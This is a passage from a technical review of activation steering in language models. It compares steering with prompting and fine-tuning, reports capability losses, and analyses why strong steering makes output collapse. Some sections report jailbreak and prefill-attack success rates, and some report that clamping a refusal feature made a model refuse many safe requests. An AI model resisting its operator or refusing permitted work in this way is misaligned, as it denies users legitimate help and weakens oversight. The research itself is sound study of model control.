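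### A case where steering kept up with fine-tuning

Logic problems have right answers, so scoring them doesn't require a judge model. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could decide if an argument is valid without being swayed by whether its conclusion is believable. Models often misjudge both valid arguments with absurd conclusions, such as "All things that have fins live in the desert; dolphins have fins; therefore dolphins live in the desert", and invalid arguments with true conclusions, such as "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers".

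The method relies on a second version of each argument with letters in place of the nouns, such as "All X need Y". Maraia and colleagues trained a small network at each of several middle layers to predict, from the activation for the original argument, what the activation for a version with letters would be. The model then reads each new argument twice. The first reading gives the predicted activation $\hat a$. During the second, the method blends it into the activation $a_t$ of each token $t$ in the argument:

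$$a_t \leftarrow (1 - \alpha_t)\, a_t + \alpha_t\, \hat a$$

The weight $\alpha_t$ rises steadily from 0 at the start of the argument to a chosen maximum at the end. Maraia and colleagues tried ten maximum values and kept the best one for each model.

The main score is accuracy multiplied by one minus the accuracy gap between arguments where logic and common sense agree and arguments where they conflict. A model that is right on 95% of the first kind and 75% of the second has an accuracy of 85% and a gap of 0.20, so it scores 85 × 0.80 = 68. In English, the average score across six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters was 58.1 without steering, 72.0 with a prompt to reason step by step, 95.9 with fine-tuning by a variant of LoRA, and 97.0 with steering.

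Steering and fine-tuning are best regarded as tied in English, despite steering's lead. Each method scored higher on three of the six models, and most of the difference comes from Mistral 7B, where steering scored 96.1 and fine-tuning 88.1. The fine-tuning results also come from only one of the three data splits that Maraia and colleagues used for steering.

For other languages, they trained the networks on English alone and fine-tuned only three of the models. The averages below cover those three.

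| Method | English | Six high-resource languages | Bengali, Swahili and Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 44.3 | 38.9 | 49.9 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 62.0 | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| Steering | 96.5 | 83.5 | 63.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.2 | 85.4 | 66.9 |

Fine-tuning was slightly ahead outside English, and both methods lost much of their benefit in the three low-resource languages.

This is good evidence that editing activations can match changing the weights on a narrow task. But Maraia and colleagues trained their networks by gradient descent on more than a thousand labelled arguments, so the result does not show that training-free control can do the same. Their method also computes a different edit for each argument, which neither a fixed steering vector nor a clamped feature can do.

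### Prompting as a rival

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train models specifically to follow instructions. That is a fair point if the question is how well researchers understand a model's activations. But an operator who wants to change a model's behaviour has a good reason to use a prompt, because the developer has already done that training.

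Prompting's advantage depends on the model being able to do what the prompt asks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped much less on the logic problems than steering or fine-tuning did, because a model can repeat the same common-sense mistake in its written reasoning. A better prompt might have helped more, such as one telling the model to replace the nouns with letters before judging the argument.

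Prompts also have no setting for strength. Rewording a prompt can strengthen or weaken its effect, but not predictably. In SteerScope, the fixed template included an instruction to mention the concept even if it made no sense in context. On the larger model in English, this template raised the concept rating by 1.45 and lowered the instruction rating by 0.51. The prompts written for each concept raised the concept rating by 1.08 and lowered the instruction rating by 0.04. An operator who wanted a result between these two would have to try other wordings, whereas with steering they would only have to change a number.

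Users can also argue with the operator's prompt or tell the model to ignore it, because the prompt and the user's message are part of the same text. Wu and colleagues list such jailbreaks among the weaknesses of both prompting and fine-tuning. A steering vector is not in the text, and the operator can add it at every token whatever the user writes, so steering may hold up better against a determined user. Neither benchmark tests this. Both measure efficacy on single, ordinary requests from users who have no reason to object. SteerScope includes harmful requests, but only to test whether steering towards an unrelated concept makes the model more likely to comply.

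## How much general ability is lost at usable strengths?

At strengths an operator might use, steering vectors usually lower scores by a few percentage points on multiple-choice tests and by more on tasks that need several steps of written work. Clamping SAE features has caused larger drops, often ten points or more even on multiple-choice tests. These are averages, and the loss in a particular case can differ greatly from them depending on the behaviour, the strength and the test.

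### Early estimates

Panickssery and colleagues first checked Contrastive Activation Addition on questions with two options and found no significant loss of general ability. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) tested long answers using MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, where GPT-4 marks each answer out of 10. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat away from harmful answers at every token and layers 2 to 22, which is a heavier edit than steering one layer. They also tried LoRA fine-tuning and two system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's text) that told the model to be cautious.

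The table shows how often jailbreak prompts and prefill attacks succeeded. A prefill attack makes the model continue from the opening words of a harmful answer.

| Method | Jailbreaks | Prefill attacks | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Steering, weak | 19.5% | 88% | 6.24 |
| Steering, medium | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Steering, strong | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| First cautious prompt | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |
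| Second cautious prompt | 15.2% | 88% | 4.44 |
| LoRA | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |

Weak and medium steering lowered the model's score by up to half a point and barely reduced jailbreaks. Strong steering lowered it by 1.86 points. This is a serious loss, because Stickland and colleagues estimate that losing one point is roughly equivalent to halving the model's pretraining compute.

LoRA stopped more jailbreaks than any steering strength and lowered the model's score by only 0.10 points. Half of its training data was ordinary conversation with answers from GPT-4, which probably helped preserve the model's general ability. The cautious prompts did more damage than strong steering because they made the model refuse many harmless requests.

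### The behaviour–capability frontier

Raj asks how far an operator can steer a model before the loss of ability exceeds a fixed limit. The study covers four models: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. It uses the same seven behaviours as Panickssery and colleagues. Steering each model towards and away from each behaviour gives 56 combinations.

For each combination, Raj fixes the layer, then picks the most effective strength within a capability-loss limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Three tests determine the loss: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage). For each test $k$, $L_k(\alpha)$ is the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy at strength $\alpha$. The worst of the three bounds decides:

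$$C(\alpha) = \min_k L_k(\alpha)$$

A strength $\alpha$ meets a limit $\varepsilon$ if $C(\alpha) \geq -\varepsilon$. For example, if the three bounds are −0.4, −1.9 and −2.6 points, $C$ is the lowest, −2.6, so the strength meets the 3-point limit but not the 1-point limit. If no useful strength meets the limit, the model stays unsteered.

Raj then keeps the layer and strength fixed and repeats the tests on new questions. A setting passes if it still clearly affects the behaviour and stays within the limit on all three capability tests.

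The effects on behaviour carried over almost fully to new questions. Across 109 distinct settings, the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. This is a modest gain, equivalent to moving from 0.50 to 0.62. The settings were less reliable at staying within the capability limit.

| Limit on loss | Combinations with a nonzero strength | Survived both retests | Survival rate |
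|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit. The other 15 did not necessarily lose more than a point of accuracy, because a setting fails whenever the lower confidence bound on its change in accuracy is more than a point below zero. For example, if steering changes the result on 8% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse, accuracy is unchanged but the setting fails. Raj acknowledges that this uncertainty may partly explain the low survival rate. The 3-point limit is a fairer test with this many questions, but more than a quarter of the settings still failed it when retested.

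The results also varied between models. At the 3-point limit, 12 of 14 settings remained for Qwen2.5 and 8 of 14 for Mistral. The test that limited the strength was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag for the other three models. An operator who checked only MMLU could easily have chosen too high a strength.

### Controls with random and shuffled directions

Any large push might change a model's answers, whatever its direction. To check this, Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three kinds of substitute vector, using 20 of each:

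- Random directions of the same length as the real vector.
- Shuffled directions, computed from the same examples after swapping the two answers in each pair with a probability of one half.
- Random directions scaled to disturb the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did.

The real vectors gained 0.124 on average, and all three kinds of substitute gained less than 0.005. Out of 109 settings, the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of random directions in 105, of shuffled directions in 79, and of directions matched on disturbance in 92. These counts are rough because there were only 20 substitutes of each kind.

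Shuffled directions were probably the hardest to beat because shuffling rarely cancels the behaviour completely. More than half of the pairs may keep their correct order by chance, and rescaling the result to full length then magnifies what remains of the real direction.

These controls are good evidence that the gains come from the learned direction. But they measure only behaviour, so they don't show whether a random vector of the same size would have reduced general ability as much.

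### What the capability limit missed

Raj also ran the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on two tests that were not used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school-level mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, rose by 6.63%.

The GSM8K figure is uncertain because Raj used only 64 problems. Each answer changes the score by 1.6 points, and only 14 of the 56 combinations showed a clear drop individually. The average is more reliable than the individual results, but every combination used the same 64 problems, so an unusual set would have biased all of them. Still, the loss tended to grow with the relative strength $\eta$ (a rank correlation of 0.57), as expected if steering causes it. The rise in perplexity was even more strongly correlated with $\eta$.

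A capability limit therefore applies only to the tested tasks. If a combination of model, behaviour, direction, layer and strength meets the 3-point limit, it is unlikely to lower scores on MMLU, ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag by more than 3 points. The limit does not cover arithmetic, programming or long conversations. An operator who needs the model to do arithmetic should include an arithmetic test when choosing the strength, and will probably have to accept a weaker effect on behaviour.

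Multiple-choice results also did not reliably predict what the models wrote. Raj had each model answer 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

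Raj could steer sycophancy up or down as intended. Steering away from refusal reduced it, but steering towards refusal did not increase it. Hallucination rose slightly when Raj steered in either direction.

When an answer hit the length cap, Raj reran it with a higher cap of 4,096 tokens. Llama 3.1 still failed to stop on 7 of 24 prompts when steered away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Raj had chosen both settings under the 3-point limit, but a multiple-choice test cannot detect this failure. The ratings in the table don't reflect it either, because Raj removed those prompts before judging.

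### Losses from steering SAE features

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about SAE features in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse more dangerous requests. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer, then asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. It refused, and fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The researchers clamped candidates from this group to 12 and measured refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a safety dataset. Feature 22373 increased refusals most consistently.

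| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Safety prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

Raising the clamp value from 10 to 12 increased the rate of correct refusals by about 5 points. But the drop in MMLU score grew from 10 points to 33, and the drop in GSM8K score grew from 13 points to 47. Random guessing on MMLU would score 25%, so at 12 the model had lost most of its measurable knowledge, and it also tended to answer C.

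Turning up the refusal feature lowered accuracy in every broad subject area, including mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in any of the benchmarks, so refusals to answer the test questions do not explain the loss. Turning up an unrelated feature, for Western philosophy, could do even more damage, so the loss does not seem specific to safety.

The result also held in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where clamping a refusal feature raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard requests from 60% to 80% but lowered MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%. However, both experiments used a single method of finding features, and the Phi-3 Mini dictionary was small by later standards, so a better feature might have lowered accuracy less.

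The safety prompt was weaker than clamping on WildGuard but barely lowered scores on the capability tests. It was slightly better than clamping against multi-turn attacks, which succeeded 56% of the time on the unsteered model, 29% with the prompt and 33% with the feature clamped to 12.

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behaviours. They steered two Llama models towards 14 styles, such as humorous, concise or empathetic, while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. They used Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. From a written description of a behaviour, the tool generates examples with and without that behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and calculates a value for each feature. GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour and coherence out of 5.

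| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unsteered | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
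| Llama 3.3 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by 17.8 points on the smaller model and 12.1 on the larger one, compared with no steering. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. Their conclusion is fair for these settings, but on the larger model the prompt hardly changed the average behaviour rating. The experiment does not show how much a prompt as effective as Auto Steer would have lowered accuracy.

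They also used only the tool's default strength. A lower strength might have kept some of the effect with much less damage, and the default may suit the larger model better than the smaller one.

### Why the reported losses disagree

Other researchers have found almost no loss. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), scores on MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, typically changed by less than 5% across the models and behaviours tested. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers measure the loss.

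Benchmarks differ in how many tokens the edit reaches. A model can answer an MMLU question in a single forward pass, by comparing the probabilities of the four letters, so if the operator steers only the last token, the edit acts once. A GSM8K solution may take a hundred tokens or more, and the edit acts on each one. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, found that MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength when they steered only the last token. When they steered every token, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. Raj's steering starts only where the answer begins, which may help explain why scores fell so much more on GSM8K than on the multiple-choice tests.

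Bhandari and Wade therefore switched to GSM8K. Steering three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards positive or negative sentiment lowered their scores by 2 to 5 points on average. The procedure favoured small losses, though, because Bhandari and Wade aimed for half of the maximum effect on sentiment and settled for 40% or 30% if the loss reached 10 points.

When every token is steered, MMLU can be a more sensitive test than benchmarks that use open-ended answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports this result for Llama 3.3 70B, comparing MMLU with two such benchmarks. The loss also depended on the rule for applying the edit. One rule kept the model within about 3 MMLU points of its unsteered score, while another lowered the score by 16 points when steering for honesty. The second rule was meant to correct only tokens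 that looked dishonest, but on this model it also treated ordinary text as dishonest and edited harmless questions.

Scoring rules also affect how much ability a model appears to lose. Sprejer and colleagues marked a response wrong if its answer was not in the required format. Bhandari and Wade found that their scoring program had failed to read some correct answers, and fixing it changed the marks of 1,644 responses. A wrongly formatted answer is a real failure if other software has to read it, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to solve the problem.

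An average can also hide a severe loss on one behaviour or task. When Sprejer and colleagues steered the 8B model to be concise, it still answered 61% of questions correctly, but accuracy fell to 25%, no better than guessing, when they steered it to be educational. Averaging over different tests can similarly hide losses, because improvements on some tests can cancel them out. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved a score, and that the ranking of methods changed from one side effect to another.

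Small differences in strength can matter too, as the jump between clamp values of 10 and 12 shows. When Bhandari and Wade steered the length of a model's reasoning, the average loss on GSM8K was 8 points at strengths where fewer than 5% of responses failed to end properly, and 53 points at strengths where at least 30% failed. Two researchers who choose slightly different strengths near a sharp drop in performance could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same vector.

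Choosing the strength on the same questions used for scoring makes the loss look smaller than it is. Suppose ten strengths each lower the score by exactly 2 points, but every measurement has a random error of about 1 point. The best-looking of the ten will appear to lower it by only about half a point on average. Yang and colleagues acknowledge some optimism of this kind in the single strengths they chose for their tests of other languages and smaller training sets. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), which also holds each method to one fixed setting, finds that gains in control often overstate how reliable steering would be in practice. In Raj's tests, all 24 settings met the 1-point limit on the questions used to choose them, but only 9 met it on new questions.

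## Why the output breaks down at high strength

Strong steering damages text for several reasons. The best understood is that token probabilities must sum to one, so a vector that raises the logits of a few tokens far enough leaves almost no probability for any others. Researchers also attribute the damage to activations unlike any that occurred in training, and to errors that build up as the model reads back tokens it processed under steering. More than one of these causes can affect the same response.

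### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove their results for a model much simpler than a real transformer. They assume that:

- Each concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts.
- Each context (the text before the next token) contains tokens from only one concept.
- A token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after any other context, and nothing else about the context matters.
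- The model has one freely adjustable vector per context and one matrix that turns the vector into logits, with no layers, attention or normalisation. Its probabilities exactly match those in the training data.

They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words.

In this model, adding $\alpha v$ to a context's vector adds $\alpha M(z)$ to the logit of each token $z$, apart from a constant that softmax ignores. $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of the token after contexts with the target concept, minus its average after contexts without it. If $p(z)$ is the token's original probability, its steered probability is

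$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

$M$ is positive for tokens in the target concept and zero or negative for all others. The rate at which a token gains or loses probability is

$$\frac{d\,p_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\,\big(M(z) - \bar M(\alpha)\big)$$

where $\bar M(\alpha)$ is the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above this average. But steering moves probability towards tokens with a high $M$, which raises the average. For most tokens the average eventually overtakes $M(z)$, and from then on they lose probability. Only the tokens with the very highest $M$ keep rising.

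The three-token vocabulary from the first section, with logits 2, 1 and 0, shows the pattern. Suppose the steering vector adds 0, 1 and 2 to those logits for each unit of $\alpha$, and the second and third tokens represent the target concept.

| $\alpha$ | Average $M$ | First token | Second token | Third token | Target concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.335 |
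| 1 | 1.00 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.910 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.950 | 0.998 |

The second token's probability peaks at $\alpha = 1$, where the average reaches that token's $M$ of 1. It then falls as the third token's probability rises, although both tokens belong to the target concept. The concept's total probability keeps rising along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 1.

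When the steering strength rises from $\alpha = 2$ to $\alpha = 4$, a test that only checks whether the concept appears would record a small improvement, even though the model goes from choosing among several words to writing the same word 95% of the time.

Tokens outside the target concept reach their highest probability at lower steering strengths than tokens inside it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that this creates a useful range of strengths, in which the target tokens are still becoming more likely and probability has not yet concentrated on a few of them. The peaks also depend on the context, so the best strength differs from prompt to prompt.

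### Does steering always make a model worse?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure overall performance by cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ for the token that actually comes next. (Perplexity is the exponential of this number.) Near $\alpha = 0$, they prove that steering increases it by approximately

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2} \times \text{the average variance of } M$$

where the variance is taken over the model's original next-token probabilities and averaged over contexts. If the original probabilities in the three-token example are the correct ones, $\alpha = 0.1$ raises the error by 0.0022 and $\alpha = 0.2$ raises it by 0.0090, about four times as much. The target concept gains 0.029 and 0.060 in probability, so doubling the strength only doubles the benefit. Weak steering is cheap because its effect grows in proportion to $\alpha$ while its cost grows with $\alpha^2$.

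Steering cannot reduce the average error in this model because perfect training has already made the probabilities correct, and no others give a lower average error. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance". Their proof covers the average error of an idealised model, and the error can still fall on individual tasks. For example, on a task where the third token is always the right answer, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 2 cuts the error from 2.41 to 0.41.

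Real models are also imperfectly trained. Developers train chat models to respond differently from ordinary web text, so these models' probabilities are not meant to predict that text as well as possible. Where a model's probabilities are slightly wrong, weak steering can correct them by chance. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests.

### The large-strength limit in a real transformer

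In the idealised model, nothing limits how far steering can raise a logit. A real transformer normalises its activations, and this leads to a different kind of failure. Suppose an operator adds $\alpha v$ at every position after some layer. The activation after the last layer is then

$$h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$$

where $h$ is the original activation at the steered layer and $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything that the later layers add. Many models use a form of normalisation called RMSNorm:

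$$\text{norm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|} \odot \gamma$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in $x$, $\gamma$ is a learned scale for each entry, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Dividing by $\|x\|$ removes the activation's length and keeps its direction.

Each later layer normalises the residual stream before using it. However large $\alpha$ becomes, the layer's input stays about the same size, so the amount it can add has a fixed upper limit. That makes $R(\alpha)$ bounded, and $h$ doesn't depend on $\alpha$ at all. Only $\alpha v$ keeps growing, and eventually the other two terms hardly affect the direction of the sum:

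$$\text{norm}(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)) \to \text{norm}(v) \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

The model multiplies its final hidden state by its output matrix to get the logits. At high strength, the logits depend only on the steering vector, not on the prompt.

As an example with only two dimensions, let $v$ be (3, −1), and suppose that $h + R$ is (2, 2) for one prompt and (−2, 1) for another. Without steering, the activations point in very different directions, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.89, 0.45) after rescaling to length 1. At $\alpha = 100$, the sums $h + R + \alpha v$ are (302, −98) and (298, −99), which rescale to (0.951, −0.309) and (0.949, −0.315), so the model would continue both prompts in almost the same way.

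In the limit of high steering strength, the next-token probabilities no longer depend on the prompt or on the tokens the model has already written. A model that always picks the most likely token will then repeat the same token until it reaches the length cap, or write nothing if that token is the one that ends a response. The prediction error therefore levels off, because more strength no longer changes the probabilities.

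The proof holds for any direction, including a random one, but doesn't give the strength at which the output starts to break down. That depends on how long $\alpha v$ is compared with the rest of the sum, which the relative strength $\eta$ roughly measures.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. For each concept, they averaged activations over 500 texts that expressed it and contrasted them with activations from 500 texts that either expressed its opposite or had been produced by the model from an empty prompt.

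Of the eight tokens that were most likely at $\alpha = 200$, most rose in probability and then fell as steering strength increased, as predicted, while a few kept rising. The words that dominated at $\alpha = 200$ usually suited the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy or "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. When steering was applied to an early layer, the dominant tokens were less often related to the concept.

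The predictions about error were also largely correct. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was lowest around $\alpha = 0$ in every model, rose in both directions and levelled off at high strengths. Steering towards evil also lowered MMLU scores as the strength increased, though the reported MMLU results cover only that one concept.

The S-curve prediction was less reliable, and the researchers describe it as "more often true than false". At each strength, they sampled 32 responses to each of 12 prompts and used a judge model to check whether the concept was present. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and less consistent on Llama 2 than on other models. In some cases, punctuation such as "-" or "." became the most likely token, so the concept disappeared from the output.

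Some irregularities came from the judge. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the measured presence of the concept rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil, and a stricter judging prompt removed most of it. The judge also accepted any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense, so a smooth S-curve is not evidence that the responses were readable.

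### Repetition and early stopping

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* examines how open-ended answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fail across seven behaviours. It divides the failures into repetition collapse, where the model repeats itself, and truncation collapse, where the response ends too soon. Collapse could set in abruptly. Some behaviours were more vulnerable than others, and steering a behaviour in one direction could be riskier than steering it in the other. An operator therefore can't assume that a strength safe for adding a behaviour is also safe for removing it, or for steering a different one.

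Collapse rates depend on how collapse is defined. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), which steers models that carry out tasks over many steps, counts repetition only when the same sentence or phrase appears at least three times with at most minor changes. It counts truncation only when a step ends mid-sentence and no later step recovers. Incoherent or contradictory text does not count, so a model can have a low collapse rate and still write nonsense. The definition also excludes answers that never end, like some of the steered answers in Raj's tests.

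The theory predicts that strong steering concentrates probability on fewer tokens, and *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) largely confirms this. It steers models between languages at every depth, in 20 combinations of model and direction. All 20 showed some kind of failure when steering was strong enough in the late layers. Repetition rose sharply there, and in 19 of the 20 the entropy of the next-token probabilities fell. (Entropy is high when many tokens are plausible and low when one or two dominate.)

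But repetition does not always come with concentrated probabilities. Steering Qwen 3.5 2B strongly from Chinese to English made the text very repetitive and sharply concentrated the probabilities. Steering it from English to Chinese could also produce very repetitive text, but without concentrating the probabilities as much. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) suggests that text also becomes repetitive because steering suppresses the continuations the model would normally favour, and repeated phrases take their place.

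*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of steering verb tense, found that sampling from the likelier tokens instead of always taking the top one had no consistent effect on the number of broken outputs. This may be because strong steering can give one token nearly all the probability. In the three-token example, a model that samples at random still writes the third token 95% of the time at $\alpha = 4$.

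### Activations unlike any in training

A second explanation is that strong steering produces activations unlike those the later layers processed during training. Natural activations probably occupy a small region of the activation space, and this region is often called the activation manifold. Pushing far enough in one direction moves activations off the manifold, and nothing in training ensures that the later layers process them sensibly.

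*Why Steering Works* builds a model of steering on this assumption. For each question it takes two prepared answers, one with the target concept and one without. The ratio of their probabilities measures how strongly the model favours the concept, and their total measures whether it still gives a valid answer at all. The second measure, called utility, peaks near zero strength, then declines and levels off. The paper explains the decline with a factor that shrinks as the activation moves away from the manifold:

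$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

Here $m$ is the steering strength, $m_0$ is the strength at which the activation is closest to the manifold, and $L$ and $p$ set how quickly validity decays. Curves of this form fit the measurements with $R^2$ above 0.95 in most cases.

The close fit is weak evidence for the explanation. The paper fits $m_0$, $L$ and $p$ separately for positive and negative strengths and adds two more constants, so it uses eight adjustable numbers to fit one smooth, single-peaked curve. It never measures the distance to the manifold. Its more useful finding is that utility follows much the same curve when a LoRA or another trained weight change is scaled up, so breakdown at high strength is not specific to steering vectors. Fine-tuning usually avoids this breakdown because training sets the size of the change.

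Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation more directly in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on a billion activations to learn what natural activations look like. After steering, they mixed noise into the activation and used the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. This moves the activation back towards natural ones while keeping most of its content. If unnatural activations cause the damage, the text should become more fluent without losing the concept.

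The results match that prediction. The correction improved the trade-off between concept strength and fluency for 500 randomly chosen SAE features, for persona vectors and for a difference-of-means vector for positive sentiment. For an SAE feature representing scientific testing methods, ordinary steering produced "the determination of the method for the determination of the method", while the corrected version produced a grammatical sentence about a testing association. In the sentiment experiment, the correction helped most when the added vector was longer than the typical activation ($\eta$ above 1). Larger diffusion models gave better results.

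This is the best evidence that unnatural activations cause some of the damage, but they don't cause all of it. In the published examples of steering towards an evil persona, the corrected responses expressed the persona more strongly but scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency, the same as the uncorrected ones. The diffusion model also treats each token separately, so it can't repair a sequence of activations that look natural individually but don't belong together.

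*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) adds some indirect support. It tests a transformer whose layers keep only the strongest components of a sparse code, so they can discard unnatural components that steering introduces. As steering strength increased, this model's fluency fell less steeply than an ordinary transformer's, and its highest concept score was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary model. The two models differ in design, though, so something else could explain the result.

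Distance from natural activations may also matter less than the vector's direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures how sensitive a model's behaviour is to small changes in the steering vector along different directions. It attributes most of the misbehaviour during generation to a small fraction of very sensitive directions. Removing the vector's components along those directions barely changed its length or overall direction, but improved open-ended text in all 25 conditions tested. Neither length nor distance alone would explain that improvement.

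### Angle and length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. If an activation has length 10 and is at right angles to the steering direction, adding a vector of length 10 turns it by 45 degrees and stretches it to 14.1. Adding a vector of length 100 turns it by 84 degrees and stretches it to 100.5. At high strengths, adding more of the vector barely changes the angle but keeps increasing the length.

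In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations. Probes given only the direction of the activation did almost as well as probes given the whole activation. Those given only its length did little better than guessing, so the information about these concepts is in the direction.

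They then turned every activation to the same angle with the steering direction and varied only its length. They set the angle by its cosine, $\gamma$, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when the activation points along the steering direction. At $\gamma = 0.7$, or about 46 degrees, keeping the original length made perplexity much worse than letting the activation grow as it does in ordinary addition. Making the turned activation 20% longer than the original activation reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the effect on the concept little.

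Changing the activation's direction too much therefore seems to do more harm than increasing its length. The increase in length is not the main cause of the damage, and a small increase helps. In another comparison that supports this, Aparin and Gaintseva added a fixed vector to the activation and then shrank the result to the activation's original length, and the model behaved much as it did with plain addition.

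They suggest that a longer activation can hold both the concept and the other information the model needs. This is hard to reconcile with normalisation, which gives the next layer the same input whatever the activation's length. A longer activation does make the later layers' contributions relatively smaller, which would limit the harm if those layers respond badly to an activation whose direction has changed a lot. The experiments covered only one layer in each model, three-quarters of the way through, and the test that directly set the length went no higher than a 20% increase.

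The angle also helps explain why one value of $\alpha$ can be too weak for some tokens and too strong for others. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation turns the activation by 27 degrees if its length is 20, and by 63 degrees if its length is 5. Aparin and Gaintseva found that activation lengths vary much more in Gemma than in the Llama and Qwen models, so adding a fixed vector would turn Gemma's activations by less consistent amounts.

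### Effects that build up

The explanations so far apply to a single token, but a response may have hundreds. To avoid recomputation, a model stores a summary of each token at every layer in the KV cache, which attention reads when processing later tokens. When steering is on, the layers after the edit store summaries computed from steered activations, so each new token receives the steering vector directly and also reads from the steered tokens before it. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that small changes can compound in this way into "oversteering". The output text also adds to the problem, since a repeated phrase makes further repetition more likely.

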